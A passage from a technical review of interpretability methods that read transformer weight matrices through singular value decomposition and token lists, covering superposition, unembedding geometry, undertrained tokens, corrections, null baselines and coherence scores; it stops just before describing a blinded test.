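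A head doesn't always have a single QK matrix to factor. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so a head has a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens. Franco and colleagues use the matrix for distance zero. In their small test model, that matrix's singular vectors still matched the concepts the head had learned to detect, including a pair whose effect depended on distance.

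Manvi and Tajreen had a similar problem with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose MLP layers multiply one set of values (the gate) by another. The raw weight matrix for the gated values failed their tests. Effective versions of the matrix passed, including one that multiplies each neuron's weights by the average value of its gate on a sample of text. The resulting vectors describe the layer's typical behaviour better, but they depend on the text as well as the weights.

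The TransformerLens documentation warns that the library's default model settings don't reproduce Millidge and Black's results very well, probably partly because those defaults fold in the gains and centre the weights. Its example code examines head 10 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, whose token lists about reading and writing stood out in the original study. Anyone comparing two sets of token lists should first check that they come from the same matrix.

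### A model can store more concepts than the SVD returns

An SVD has no more terms than the rank of the matrix, so an OV matrix of rank 64 gives at most 64 pairs of singular vectors. The left singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, and so are the right singular vectors. A model can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The SVD can't return all of those directions separately.

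Suppose a matrix reads three concepts in a two-dimensional space, with directions 120 degrees apart, and writes each one back along its own direction. The three terms sum to 1.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as the singular vectors, and the original three directions can't be recovered from the matrix.

Ahmad and colleagues describe heads and MLP layers as combinations of orthogonal subfunctions. But the SVD of any matrix, even a random one, produces orthogonal directions, so finding them isn't evidence that a head has separate functions. That evidence has to come from their intervention experiments.

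Superposition can also produce large weights that serve no purpose. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, traces the direct path from the token "IN" to the logits in a real transformer. The largest weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The note treats this weight as interference from other things stored in the same weights. Such interference could also put a token near the top of a readout.

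Singular vectors may plausibly mix fewer concepts in attention heads than in other parts of a model. One reader of Millidge and Black's study suggested that OV and QK matrices might specialise in a few concepts because of their low rank. If so, their singular vectors should be easier to interpret than those of the larger MLP matrices, and much easier than those of the token embeddings. Millidge and Black added that even when concepts outnumber directions, a model may place related concepts close together, in which case a singular vector could represent a useful average of them.

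Franco and colleagues tested the idea in a model small enough for them to know every concept's direction. It stored 20 concepts in 10 dimensions and had one attention head, which they trained to attend when the query token contained one particular concept and the key token another. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with those two concepts. In a larger version with 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs, and all 40 concepts lined up with singular vectors. The directions of the concepts the head used had also become orthogonal to the others, so training can create the orthogonality that the SVD assumes.

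The match between singular vectors and concepts depends on the concepts being spread fairly evenly through the space. For a head that detects one pair, x and y, Franco and colleagues prove that the singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y, where Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how all the query-side and key-side concepts are distributed. The vectors point exactly along x and y if the concepts are spread evenly, but tilt away from them otherwise.

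Using sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for concepts, Franco and colleagues measured an unevenness between 10 and 55 in GPT-2, depending on the layer. Their theoretical guarantee requires a value below 0.5. In the small model, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 even near the top of GPT-2's range, and they call this good alignment. But a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, which leaves 44% of the vector's squared length in other directions, enough to put many unrelated tokens on a list.

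They also gave a head with five dimensions more pairs than it had dimensions, up to ten. The pairs that mattered least all shared the direction with the smallest singular value, and the head could no longer distinguish them, but the other directions mostly kept one pair each. This gives the reply about low rank some support, at least in a small model and for the strongest directions.

For real models the evidence is indirect, because nobody has a list of the true concepts. Franco and colleagues found that one to four singular vector pairs were typically enough to account for the attention that the selected heads in Pythia-160M gave to a token. When they rotated the vectors at random, one to four pairs were no longer typically enough. All of this concerns QK matrices, for which Millidge and Black found the token lists unreadable. A singular vector may therefore match a concept quite well and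 still have a useless token list.

### Splitting the matrix into tiles

Manvi and Tajreen asked whether the SVD of a whole matrix gives the directions a component actually writes. They compared it with tiled SVD, a simple alternative that cuts the matrix into blocks of input columns and factors each block separately. The resulting directions are orthogonal within a block but not necessarily across blocks.

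For each write direction, they measured what share of the component's output lay along it. For one token, this share is the squared length of the output along the direction, divided by the output's total squared length. They averaged the share over 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and subtracted the share for a random direction. The table gives the mean result per direction for W_out and for the attention output matrix, which covers all the heads in a layer.

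| Layer | W_out, tiled | W_out, whole | Attention output, tiled | Attention output, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

In most layers, a tiled direction of W_out captures about seven to eleven times as much of the output as a whole-matrix direction, but in the final layer the two capture about the same amount. For attention, the factor is two to four. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises its local structure poorly.

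The comparison is less fair to the whole-matrix SVD than it looks. At the default settings, Manvi and Tajreen divide W_out into 18 blocks and take two directions from each, for a total of 36. The output shares of 36 orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so their average is at most about 0.028. The whole-matrix scores reach roughly half of that limit. For the attention matrix, with eight directions, the limit is 0.125. Apart from the final-layer tie, every tiled score in the table is above the limit for its matrix. At those settings, this is possible only if the tiled directions overlap and count much of the same output several times.

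The result still supports the modest claim that a typical tiled direction lies closer to what the component writes than a typical whole-matrix direction does. It doesn't show that a set of tiled directions describes the output better than a set of whole-matrix directions. Manvi and Tajreen have a second measure that accounts for overlap between directions, but they compare its results only with those for random directions. They also note that taking more directions per block mostly adds redundancy.

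Manvi and Tajreen's work shows that comparing a direction only with the output of its own block can be misleading. Blocks one column wide score about 0.999 on this measure because a single column can only write along itself, but the same columns score close to zero when compared with the component's full output. Manvi and Tajreen also steer the model along the tiled directions, which is a separate test, and they do not claim that the directions have human-readable meanings.

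### Decompositions without the right-angle rule

Other recent methods give up orthogonality to separate overlapping concepts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, like SVD terms, but allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. They train the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given input. The pieces not needed on that input should be removable in any combination without changing the model's output, and training enforces this by searching for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

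The method has been compared to an SVD that takes into account what later parts of the network do with each piece. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, it found pieces that were mostly easy to interpret. In attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. If that holds more widely, factoring one head's OV matrix may split a single mechanism into parts, each with its own token list. The drawback is that, unlike an SVD, this method needs data and a long training run.

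*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) also uses only weights, but decomposes one neuron at a time. Its method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that score very high or very low on a few tokens and near the middle on the rest. It measures this with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. After finding one direction, ROTATE masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, 50 times in all. The resulting directions don't have to be at right angles to each other.

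Avrahamy and colleagues report that ROTATE finds the same directions from different random starting points. Singular vectors need a similar stability check. Readable token lists are weak evidence for ROTATE's directions, because the method searches for directions with a few standout tokens. So they also used a language model to describe each direction and write texts that fit the description. In two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 71% of the descriptions led to texts that activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. For descriptions based on sparse autoencoders, the range was 33% to 49%.

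Gentile and colleagues keep the singular vectors but describe each one as a mixture of a few concepts with positive weights. They add one concept at a time to account for what the earlier ones leave unexplained. They do this because a list of nearest words can miss part of a vector's meaning. In their example, a vector for "a red apple" might get the label "red" or "apple" but not both. With their method, one vector in CLIP came out as a mixture of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", among others.

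This can reveal a vector that mixes several concepts, but the procedure gives a bonus to candidate concepts that resemble those already chosen. The bonus makes descriptions easier to read, and it also makes a vector with two unrelated meanings more likely to get a description of only one. Comparing descriptions produced with and without the bonus would be a simple way to find such cases.

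## What the top of the token list shows and hides

Even when a singular vector is stable, its token list depends on how the researcher ranks the scores and where they cut the ranking. A token can rank highly because its unembedding vector points in a similar direction to the singular vector or because its unembedding vector is long, and the list doesn't show which. A list of the top ten tokens also leaves out almost all of the ranking.

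### Length and alignment

The score of token t on a write direction w is a dot product, which has three factors:

score = |w| × |u_t| × cos θ_t

Here u_t is the token's row of the unembedding, the bars mean length, and θ_t is the angle between w and u_t. The factor |w| is the same for every token (1 for a singular vector), so the ranking depends only on |u_t| and cos θ_t.

In the earlier toy model, "dog" scored 3.0 and "puppy" 2.8 on the write direction (0.8, 0.6), although "puppy" lies closer to that direction. The effect is larger if we add "kennel", whose short vector points exactly along the direction, and a semicolon, whose long vector points about 55 degrees away from it.

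| Token | Vector | Length | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semicolon | (6, −2) | 6.32 | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| dog | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| puppy | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| kennel | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

With k = 2, ranking by score gives "semicolon, dog", and ranking by cosine gives "kennel, puppy".

The score is the right quantity for a claim about the output because it measures how far the direction raises a token's logit. The cosine measures how similar the direction is to a token's vector, which is closer to what people want from a label. Gentile and colleagues rank by cosine, which fits CLIP because CLIP compares images and captions by angle, but a language model's logits also depend on the lengths of the token vectors. Ranking by cosine ignores length, so a very short token vector can rank high even if it is mostly noise left over from the start of training.

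### Why common and undertrained tokens reach the ends

Long vectors are only part of the explanation. Token vectors in a language model often have a large component in common. Write each one as the average token vector m plus a deviation, u_t = m + d_t. The score is then

w·u_t = w·m + w·d_t

The first part is the same for every token, so it can't change the ranking. It can't change the model's prediction either, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

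But a token that lacks the common component stands out. Suppose ordinary tokens score −3 on average along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A token whose vector is almost zero scores about 0, which is five standard deviations above the average and puts it at the top of the list. If the direction pointed the other way, the same token would be at the bottom. In both cases, the direction has nothing to do with the token's meaning.

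Tokens like this exist because of how training updates the unembedding. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient for a token's logit is the token's predicted probability, minus one if the token is the correct answer. A training step therefore moves the correct token's vector towards the model's final state and every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to that token's probability. A token that never occurs in the training text is only pushed away, and the pushes fade as its probability approaches zero. Since all such tokens get similar pushes, they can end up with similar vectors and appear in a list together.

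*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* traces these undertrained tokens to a mismatch between the text developers use to build the vocabulary and the text they use to train the model. It looks for them without running the model, by summing the absolute values of each token vector's components along all the singular directions of the unembedding. This sum, the token's score, is a measure of the vector's length. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the lowest-scoring tokens are reserved entries that decode to nothing. Just above them are Chinese gambling and lottery spam and a known "glitch token", which makes a model behave erratically when it appears in the input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a large group of tokens, many of them Thai, Arabic or Hebrew, have almost exactly the same minimum score.

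The method flags any token more than two standard deviations below the average. This flags 4.9% of the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B (9,819 tokens), 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B. Nobody has calibrated the threshold against labelled glitch tokens, and some of the flagged tokens are probably just rare. Even so, a few thousand tokens with short, similar vectors are enough to fill a top-10 list.

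Very common tokens appear at the ends of the list for a different reason. A model often has to favour common words, for instance when it can't predict the next token well, and GPT-2 has a direction that does this. Katz and colleagues passed a vector of zeros through GPT-2 medium's final normalisation and unembedding. The top tokens were a comma, "the" and "and", and the bottom ones were "VIDIA", "advertisement" and "Companies". With an input of zero, only the normalisation's learned offset reaches the unembedding, so the offset alone produces this ranking. A singular vector that overlaps with the offset will tend to have common tokens at one end and rare fragments at the other, regardless of its other effects.

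### What the largest unembedding directions contain

The unembedding has singular vectors of its own, and they affect every other token list. Write its singular values as s₁, s₂ and so on, its read directions as v₁, v₂ and so on, and the matching patterns of token scores as a₁, a₂ and so on. The scores for any write direction w are then

W_U w = s₁(v₁·w)a₁ + s₂(v₂·w)a₂ + …

A small overlap with v₁ has a large effect if s₁ is large. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports a first singular value of 135 and a second of 23 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a unit-length write direction has only 4% of its squared length along v₁, its overlap with v₁ is 0.2, and the first term has size 135 × 0.2 = 27. The other terms, which come from the remaining 96%, have a combined size of at most 23 × 0.98, or about 22, so the first term would still be larger.

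The top tokens on the unembedding's leading directions vary between models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction has punctuation and words such as "the", "to" and "for". In Gemma-2-2B, the first and fifth directions both have English spellings from before the nineteenth century that use the long s, such as "itſelf". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several leading directions have Korean characters with no common meaning. If old spellings appear in the token list for one of Gemma's attention heads, they may come from the unembedding's first direction rather than from anything particular the head does.

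*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* computes the SVD without first subtracting the average token vector, so the largest singular value may mostly reflect the component that all tokens share. That shared component would not change token rankings or predictions. It also raises the cosine similarity between any two tokens, which may inflate the paper's coherence measure, the average similarity between pairs of a direction's top 20 tokens. Gemma's old-spellings direction scores 0.88 on this measure. Repeating the SVD after subtracting the average would show how much of the largest singular value and the coherence score remains.

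### The smallest directions can decide between likely tokens

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) used ten language models with up to 8 billion parameters to test whether only the large directions are worth reading. Xu folded the final normalisation's gain into the unembedding, centred it over the vocabulary, and sorted its singular directions into twenty equal bands. In 1,024 documents, Xu then replaced the part of the model's final state that lay in the band with the smallest singular values with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

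In every model, the bottom-band changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from the bottom band's small singular values. But they changed the predicted probabilities and the next-token loss several times as much as the random changes did.

This is because only a few tokens are plausible at any one position. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the" might continue with "cup" or "glass". If each has a probability of about 50%, raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the split to about 73% and 27%. Raising the logit of a one-in-a-million token by 5 increases its probability to only about 150 in a million. The second change is much larger by a measure that counts every token equally.

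Xu found that the bottom band, which holds 5% of the directions, contains several times 5% of the squared length of the difference between the vectors of the two most probable tokens. Much of this excess is common to frequent tokens in general. For pairs drawn according to how often the model predicts them, the bottom band's share was 7 to 11 times its share for pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary. For the two most probable tokens in a given context, the share was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the pairs drawn by prediction frequency.

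The effect varies across documents. The bottom-band change altered the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

A write direction that lies mostly in this band would have nearly flat scores, with its top ten tokens barely ahead of the next thousand. It could still determine whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass", even if neither is among its top tokens, though most readers would call it noise. Xu changed the model's final state, not the singular vectors of heads or MLP layers, so how often a component's write directions behave this way is an open question. An easy precaution is to check both a direction's highest and lowest scores and the differences between its scores for tokens that compete in real text.

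### Corrections and what they cost

**Centring** can mean two things. The first kind subtracts the average token vector, m, from every token vector. This leaves the ranking by score unchanged but changes the ranking by cosine and the SVD of the unembedding. It doesn't remove undertrained tokens from the list. The near-zero vector in the earlier example becomes roughly −m and stays at the top. The second kind is the centring of weights described earlier, which subtracts the mean of the write direction's coordinates from each coordinate. This suits GPT-2 but not Llama or Qwen models, whose normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, so centring would remove a component that affects the logits.

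Applying the final normalisation's gain can change the readout a lot. Xu found a few coordinates in the Qwen3 models with gains close to zero. These gains create two or three directions that hardly reach the logits, yet in the two models these directions held 38% and 43% of the squared length of the average bottom-band change. Without the gain, a readout would score tokens using activity that the final normalisation mostly removes. However, the final gain only suits the direct route to the output. If a later layer reads the direction, that layer's own normalisation applies instead. The final normalisation's offset should be left out, because the model adds it regardless of what the component writes.

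**Removing the leading unembedding directions** takes away the part of w along v₁ to v_k. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) did this in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* for the output vectors of individual MLP neurons, with k set to 0, 1, 4 and 8. They compared neurons whose input and output vectors were strongly coupled with three control groups, in models they had trained themselves. In the largest model, the tokens promoted by the coupled neurons had a median frequency rank of 9,249 before any removal, compared with 11,033 to 12,159 for the controls (a lower rank means a more common token). The gap narrowed as they removed leading directions, so some of the apparent preference for common tokens came from a few unembedding directions.

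Oh and colleagues also report that after the first removal, the vectors kept a median of at least 99.9% of their original length. This rules out lost length as the reason the lists changed. Anyone who uses this correction should also report how much of the length remains.

Removing these directions can also hide what a component actually does. In Molina's study, the heads with the largest outputs mostly promoted common tokens, and this correction could make such a head appear to do something else. The leading directions also matter for prediction. When Xu replaced the top band with its average, the loss rose by 0.96 to 1.75 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) in nine of the ten models. That band holds 5% of all directions, usually far more than eight, so the result is more a reason for caution about large k than about k = 1.

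A vector's length matters when a researcher passes it through the whole final normalisation, including the offset. GPT-2 adds 0.00001 to the variance before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. In GPT-2 medium, an ordinary vector has a length of about 32 after the division, but one that starts with a length of 0.001 ends up at about 0.3, so the offset determines most of the token list.

A very short vector can give the same top tokens as a vector of zeros. Katz and colleagues saw this in gradients, the changes that a training step makes to the weights. They computed the step that would train GPT-2 medium to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", and projected each neuron's part of it in one MLP layer onto the vocabulary. The longest vectors had "Paris" at the top, while the shortest had the comma, "the" and "and", as the vector of zeros did. When they rescaled the short vectors before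 projecting them, tokens related to the new answer appeared. Rescaling also hides how little a short vector does, so they coloured each result by the vector's original length. Singular vectors avoid the problem because they have length one, unless a researcher multiplies them by a small singular value before projecting them.

**Filtering out rare tokens** makes the lists tidier but removes some correct answers. The lowest-scoring tokens in Gemma-2-2B include single ASCII characters, and those in Qwen2.5-1.5B include the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". A filter would hide a head that handled Thai or single letters. Gentile and colleagues found the same problem with concept lists for CLIP. Two commonly used lists leave out unsafe terms, so nobody could use them to find the directions in CLIP that represent violence or nudity.

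Reporting each token's frequency in a body of text removes no tokens from the list and lets readers judge for themselves. Oh and colleagues list one neuron whose top tokens include "and", a comma and a hyphen. The median frequency rank is 15 for the sixteen tokens at its top end and about 32,700 for the sixteen at its bottom end, which shows that this neuron mostly separates common tokens from rare ones. Such clear cases seem unusual, since only 2 of 1,152 strongly coupled neurons met the paper's strict rule for this pattern. The ranks also depend on the text used to count the tokens. Gemma's old spellings would look rare in modern web text but common in eighteenth-century books.

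### How much of a vector ten tokens can describe

A list of the top ten tokens covers 0.02% of GPT-2's vocabulary and 0.004% of Gemma-2-2B's. This small share matters because a coherent list is poorly suited to capturing most of what the vector contains.

Suppose k tokens each have cosine similarity c with the write direction and r with one another. The sum of their vectors, scaled to length one, has this cosine with the direction:

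c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose the top k tokens have unit-length embeddings, each with cosine c to the singular vector and cosine r to every other embedding. As k grows, the cosine between their average and the singular vector approaches c/√r. With c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, five tokens give a cosine of 0.39 and fifty give only 0.42. If the tokens are less alike, with r = 0.1, five give 0.57 and fifty give 0.87. Similar tokens make a list easy to read, but each new one adds little information to the others. This may partly explain why Millidge and Black got a cosine of only about 0.5 when they converted top tokens back into a vector.

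Gentile and colleagues measured this trade-off in CLIP. They described each write direction of the attention heads in the last four layers with 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. To measure coherence, they had a language model rate how well the concepts in each description fitted together, from 1 to 5. To measure fidelity, they rebuilt the vector from the concepts and took its cosine similarity with the original.

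Lists of the concepts most similar to the vector were highly coherent but reconstructed it poorly, and lengthening them from 5 concepts to 50 didn't improve the reconstruction much. This held in all four layers, and in the last layer it also held for read directions.

Their alternative, the mixture of a few concepts described earlier, builds on matching pursuit, a standard method. After adding a concept, it refits all the weights and subtracts the fitted sum from the vector. It then picks the concept whose dot product with the remainder is largest.

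In a two-dimensional example, the vector (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.80 with "red" at (1, 0), 0.74 with "scarlet" at (0.995, −0.1) and 0.60 with "apple" at (0, 1). A top-2 list therefore shows "red" and "scarlet" but omits "apple". Matching pursuit also picks "red" first, with a weight of 0.8, and subtracts it. The remainder is (0, 0.6), which is exactly 0.6 times "apple", so it picks "apple" second.

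On CLIP's real directions, matching pursuit rebuilt the vectors well but often chose concepts that had little to do with one another. Gentile and colleagues' bonus for similar concepts addresses this. With the bonus, the method becomes Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), which gives each candidate the score

(dot product with the remainder) + λ × (average similarity to the concepts already chosen)

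With λ = 0, COMP is ordinary matching pursuit. Gentile and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.3. At that setting, "apple" in the example scores 0.60 in the second round and "scarlet" about 0.24, so COMP still picks "apple". If the vector were (0.98, 0.2), "apple" would score 0.20 and "scarlet" about 0.28, so COMP would pick "scarlet" and the description would omit the weaker meaning. λ therefore determines how strong a second meaning must be to appear in the description.

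COMP's descriptions were nearly as coherent as the top-k lists and much more faithful to the vectors. Its description of one direction was "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". None would be a good label alone, but together they suggest that the direction represents pairs.

No method rebuilt every vector perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the missing part may be noise or content that words don't capture. In support, they replaced the last layer's singular vectors with the rebuilt versions and found that the model classified images almost as accurately as before. This test is stronger the more the layer matters for the task, so they also measured accuracy with all of the layer's heads switched off.

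The choice of concept set also matters. ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than three smaller sets, of about 3,500, 15,000 and 153,000 entries, regardless of method. In a language model, the concept set is normally the model's vocabulary, and many of its entries are word fragments. COMP could also run on tokens, but it could not name an idea that no small group of tokens expresses.

### What to report with a token list

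A reader can judge a token list much better if it comes with the following:

1. **The exact formula.** This includes the centring, the gain, any directions removed, any tokens filtered out, and whether the ranking uses scores or cosines.
2. **The spread of all the scores.** A list whose tenth token lies eight standard deviations above the mean, with a clear gap below it, is different from one where hundreds of tokens follow close behind. Giving each listed token's score in standard deviations is enough to tell them apart.
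3. **Several values of k.** If the label fits the top 10 but not the top 50, it may describe only a few unusual tokens.
4. **Both ends of the ranking.** The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and frequency effects are easiest to spot when common tokens fill one end and rare ones the other.
5. **The length and corpus frequency of each listed token.**
6. **How well the listed tokens rebuild the vector, at each k.** This figure needs a comparison with random directions, because a large enough set of tokens can rebuild almost anything. With 768 linearly independent token vectors and weights of either sign, it is possible to reproduce any direction in GPT-2 small exactly.

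## Comparing readouts with chance

A null comparison measures how often a direction with no learned role would produce a token list that looks as good as the one being studied. The list itself doesn't show this, even with its scores, token lengths and corpus frequencies attached. The researcher runs the same readout and labelling on directions, matrices or token lists that have no learned role, and counts how many pass.

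People and language models are quick to find themes in lists of words. In GPT-OSS-120B, one singular direction of the unembedding has top tokens that include "auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot". *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* suggests that these share a concept of authority, legitimacy and their subversion. That may be right, but a determined reader could find a shared concept in many lists of six words.

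The more lists a researcher searches, the more will look meaningful by chance. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, each head's OV matrix has 64 write directions, and each direction gives two lists, one for each end. That makes 24 × 16 × 64 × 2 = 49,152 lists. If all of them were meaningless and a reader wrongly accepted 1%, the reader would accept about 490 lists, more than one per head on average. A researcher who shows the ten best lists in a model should therefore compare them with the ten best from an equally large set of null lists, not with ten null lists picked at random.

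### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports that the activations of a single neuron in BERT, an older Google language model, can seem to encode one simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of activations, which correspond to directions that need not line up with any one neuron.

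Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to common text collections, which cover only a narrow part of possible English. A pattern that holds in one collection may therefore fail in another.

This result doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2's singular vectors, because it concerns the model's activity on text, whereas a token readout uses only weights and ranks vocabulary entries. But geometry could make token lists misleading too. The unembedding places related tokens near one another, so the tokens at the end of an arbitrary direction may look related.

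### The Gaussian control

Millidge and Black's control suggests that this effect is small for token lists. They applied the readout to random Gaussian matrices, whose entries are drawn independently from a bell curve, and reported no semantic structure.

Each singular vector of a Gaussian matrix is equally likely to point in any direction. Using such a matrix as the control therefore amounts to drawing random directions, and it shows only what the readout produces for them.

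Even random directions should give slightly coherent lists. Suppose all token vectors have the same length once their average is subtracted. In GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any one token has a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. The highest-scoring of the 50,257 tokens will typically be about 4.25 standard deviations above zero. Say this token is "dog", and "dogs" has a cosine of 0.7 with it. Then "dogs" will average about 0.7 × 4.25 ≈ 3.0 standard deviations above zero, with a spread of about 0.7. The cutoff for the top ten is about 3.5, so "dogs" has roughly a one in five chance of reaching it, compared with one in 5,000 for an arbitrary token.

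A random direction should thus give a list with some pairs and small clusters of related words, but seldom one theme that covers most of the list. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) examines top-20 word lists from directions in a 300-dimensional word embedding. It notes that many distinct groups of words lie near any direction, so two directions at a modest angle can have lists with no words in common.

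Millidge and Black judged the Gaussian lists by eye. They don't say how many they read, how many had a partial theme, or whether the reading was blinded. They also don't report running their GPT-3 labeller on these lists. That omission is serious because their 70 to 80% figure depends on the labeller, which they suspected of inventing themes.

A simple formula shows how much the missing number matters. Let t be the true share of lists with a theme, s the share of those that the labeller accepts, and f the share of themeless lists that it also accepts. The pass rate is

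p = ts + (1 − t)f, so t = (p − f)/(s − f)

If the pass rate is 75% and s is 95%, the true share of themed lists is 76% when f is 10%, 56% when f is 50%, and 20% when f is 70%. Running the labeller on a few hundred lists from random directions would be enough to estimate f.

### Choosing a null

Every null keeps some properties of the trained model and destroys others. If the trained model's token lists are more coherent than the null's, the properties the null keeps cannot explain the coherence by themselves.

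Uniformly random directions are read through the same unembedding as a component's directions, with the same token clusters, very common tokens and undertrained tokens. If the component's directions give more readable token lists than the random ones, they point towards clusters of related tokens more than arbitrary directions do. This is a fairly weak test, because a trained model's activity is spread very unevenly over the residual stream. Any direction that follows this uneven spread may give a more readable list than a uniformly random one, whichever component it came from.

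A stricter null draws random directions that match the covariance of the model's activations, meaning how much they vary along each direction. The researcher records the residual stream while the model runs on text, draws vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and scales each to length one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100,000 tokens of web text. If a head's singular vectors don't score higher than these random directions, the themes may come from the residual stream as a whole and not from the head. This null can be too strict for a component that causes much of the variation.

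Random rotations test whether the SVD's choice of axes matters. If the columns of a matrix W are a head's write directions, multiplying W by a random rotation Q gives columns that span the same subspace but are different mixtures of the original directions. If a head's lists are all about places and the rotated lists are just as coherent, the evidence would still support the claim that the head writes about places, but not the claim that its third direction is about cities. Rotating only within groups of directions with similar singular values tests for the instability that near ties cause.

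Untrained models need more care as a baseline because redrawing all the weights also destroys the clusters in the unembedding. Almost no list could then be coherent, so any trained model would score better than this baseline. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* has this weakness in one of its controls, which uses random embeddings, but it also compares its lists with the principal components of the real embeddings. One of those components separated words such as "insolent" and "ungrateful" from technical and business terms. The vocabulary came from a set chosen to span pleasant and unpleasant words, so such a theme was bound to appear. A null should therefore use the same vocabulary as the real readout, including any filters.

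Keeping the trained embedding and unembedding while redrawing everything else avoids the first problem. But for a readout from the weights alone, this is mostly equivalent to drawing uniformly random directions again, because a head with independent Gaussian weights has no preferred write direction. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix does much the same while preserving the exact set of weights. Partly trained checkpoints keep more structure and can show when in training the themes appear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends these and several other computational nulls, such as redrawing a single block of the model, and stresses that each is suited to a different question.

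Frequency-matched token lists test the labeller instead of the direction. The researcher replaces every token in a real list with one of similar frequency and form, for example swapping one capitalised word fragment for another. If the labeller accepts these lists as often as the real ones, it may be responding only to how common the tokens are. This check would be especially useful for lists of very common tokens, like the one labelled "prepositions" in Millidge and Black's prompt.

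### Scoring coherence

A reader of Millidge and Black's study noticed that its tables resemble the output of topic models, an older technique that sorts the words of a document collection into themes. Topic-modeling researchers have long had to measure whether the words in a list share a theme.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* adapts an earlier measure into a coherence score, the average cosine between the vectors of a direction's top 20 tokens. The score is partly circular when the same vectors were used to rank the tokens. If twenty tokens each have a cosine of 0.5 with a direction and nothing else in common, their average cosine with one another is 0.5² = 0.25, which happens to equal the average reported for Qwen2.5-1.5B's first 30 directions. The score also doesn't always reflect whether the tokens share a meaning. Several of Qwen's Korean-character directions score above 0.6 although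 their tokens have no common meaning, while a GPT-OSS-120B direction with category nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scores 0.10, below that model's average of 0.14.

Co-occurrence in documents gives a score that doesn't use the model's vectors. *A comparative study of transformer-based embeddings for topic coherence* (2026) describes several versions built on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For words i and j, this is

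NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

where P(i) is the share of documents that contain i, and P(i, j) the share that contain both. It is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that only ever occur together. If two words each appear in 1% of documents and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is about 0.74. Averaging over all pairs gives a score for the list. Since many tokens are word fragments, the counts should come from text split by the model's own tokeniser.

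Human or machine raters can recognise themes that co-occurrence misses. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) has GPT-4.1 rate how related a topic's top ten items are on a scale from 1 to 3. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 has to find an "intruder", an item from a different topic mixed in with the rest. The intruder test suits token lists because it has a correct answer. With nine real tokens and one intruder, a random guess is right 10% of the time, and the chance of guessing right in at least three of five rounds is less than 1%. The intruder must match the other tokens in frequency and form, or the rater could spot it without noticing any theme.

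Different forms of the same word should count once, because even a random direction tends to pick up small clusters of spelling variants. The animal list in Millidge and Black's GPT-3 prompt has fifteen entries but only five distinct words or stems: dog, puppy, cat, kitten and vet.

### A blinded test

With a score and a null in hand, the test itself is straightforward:

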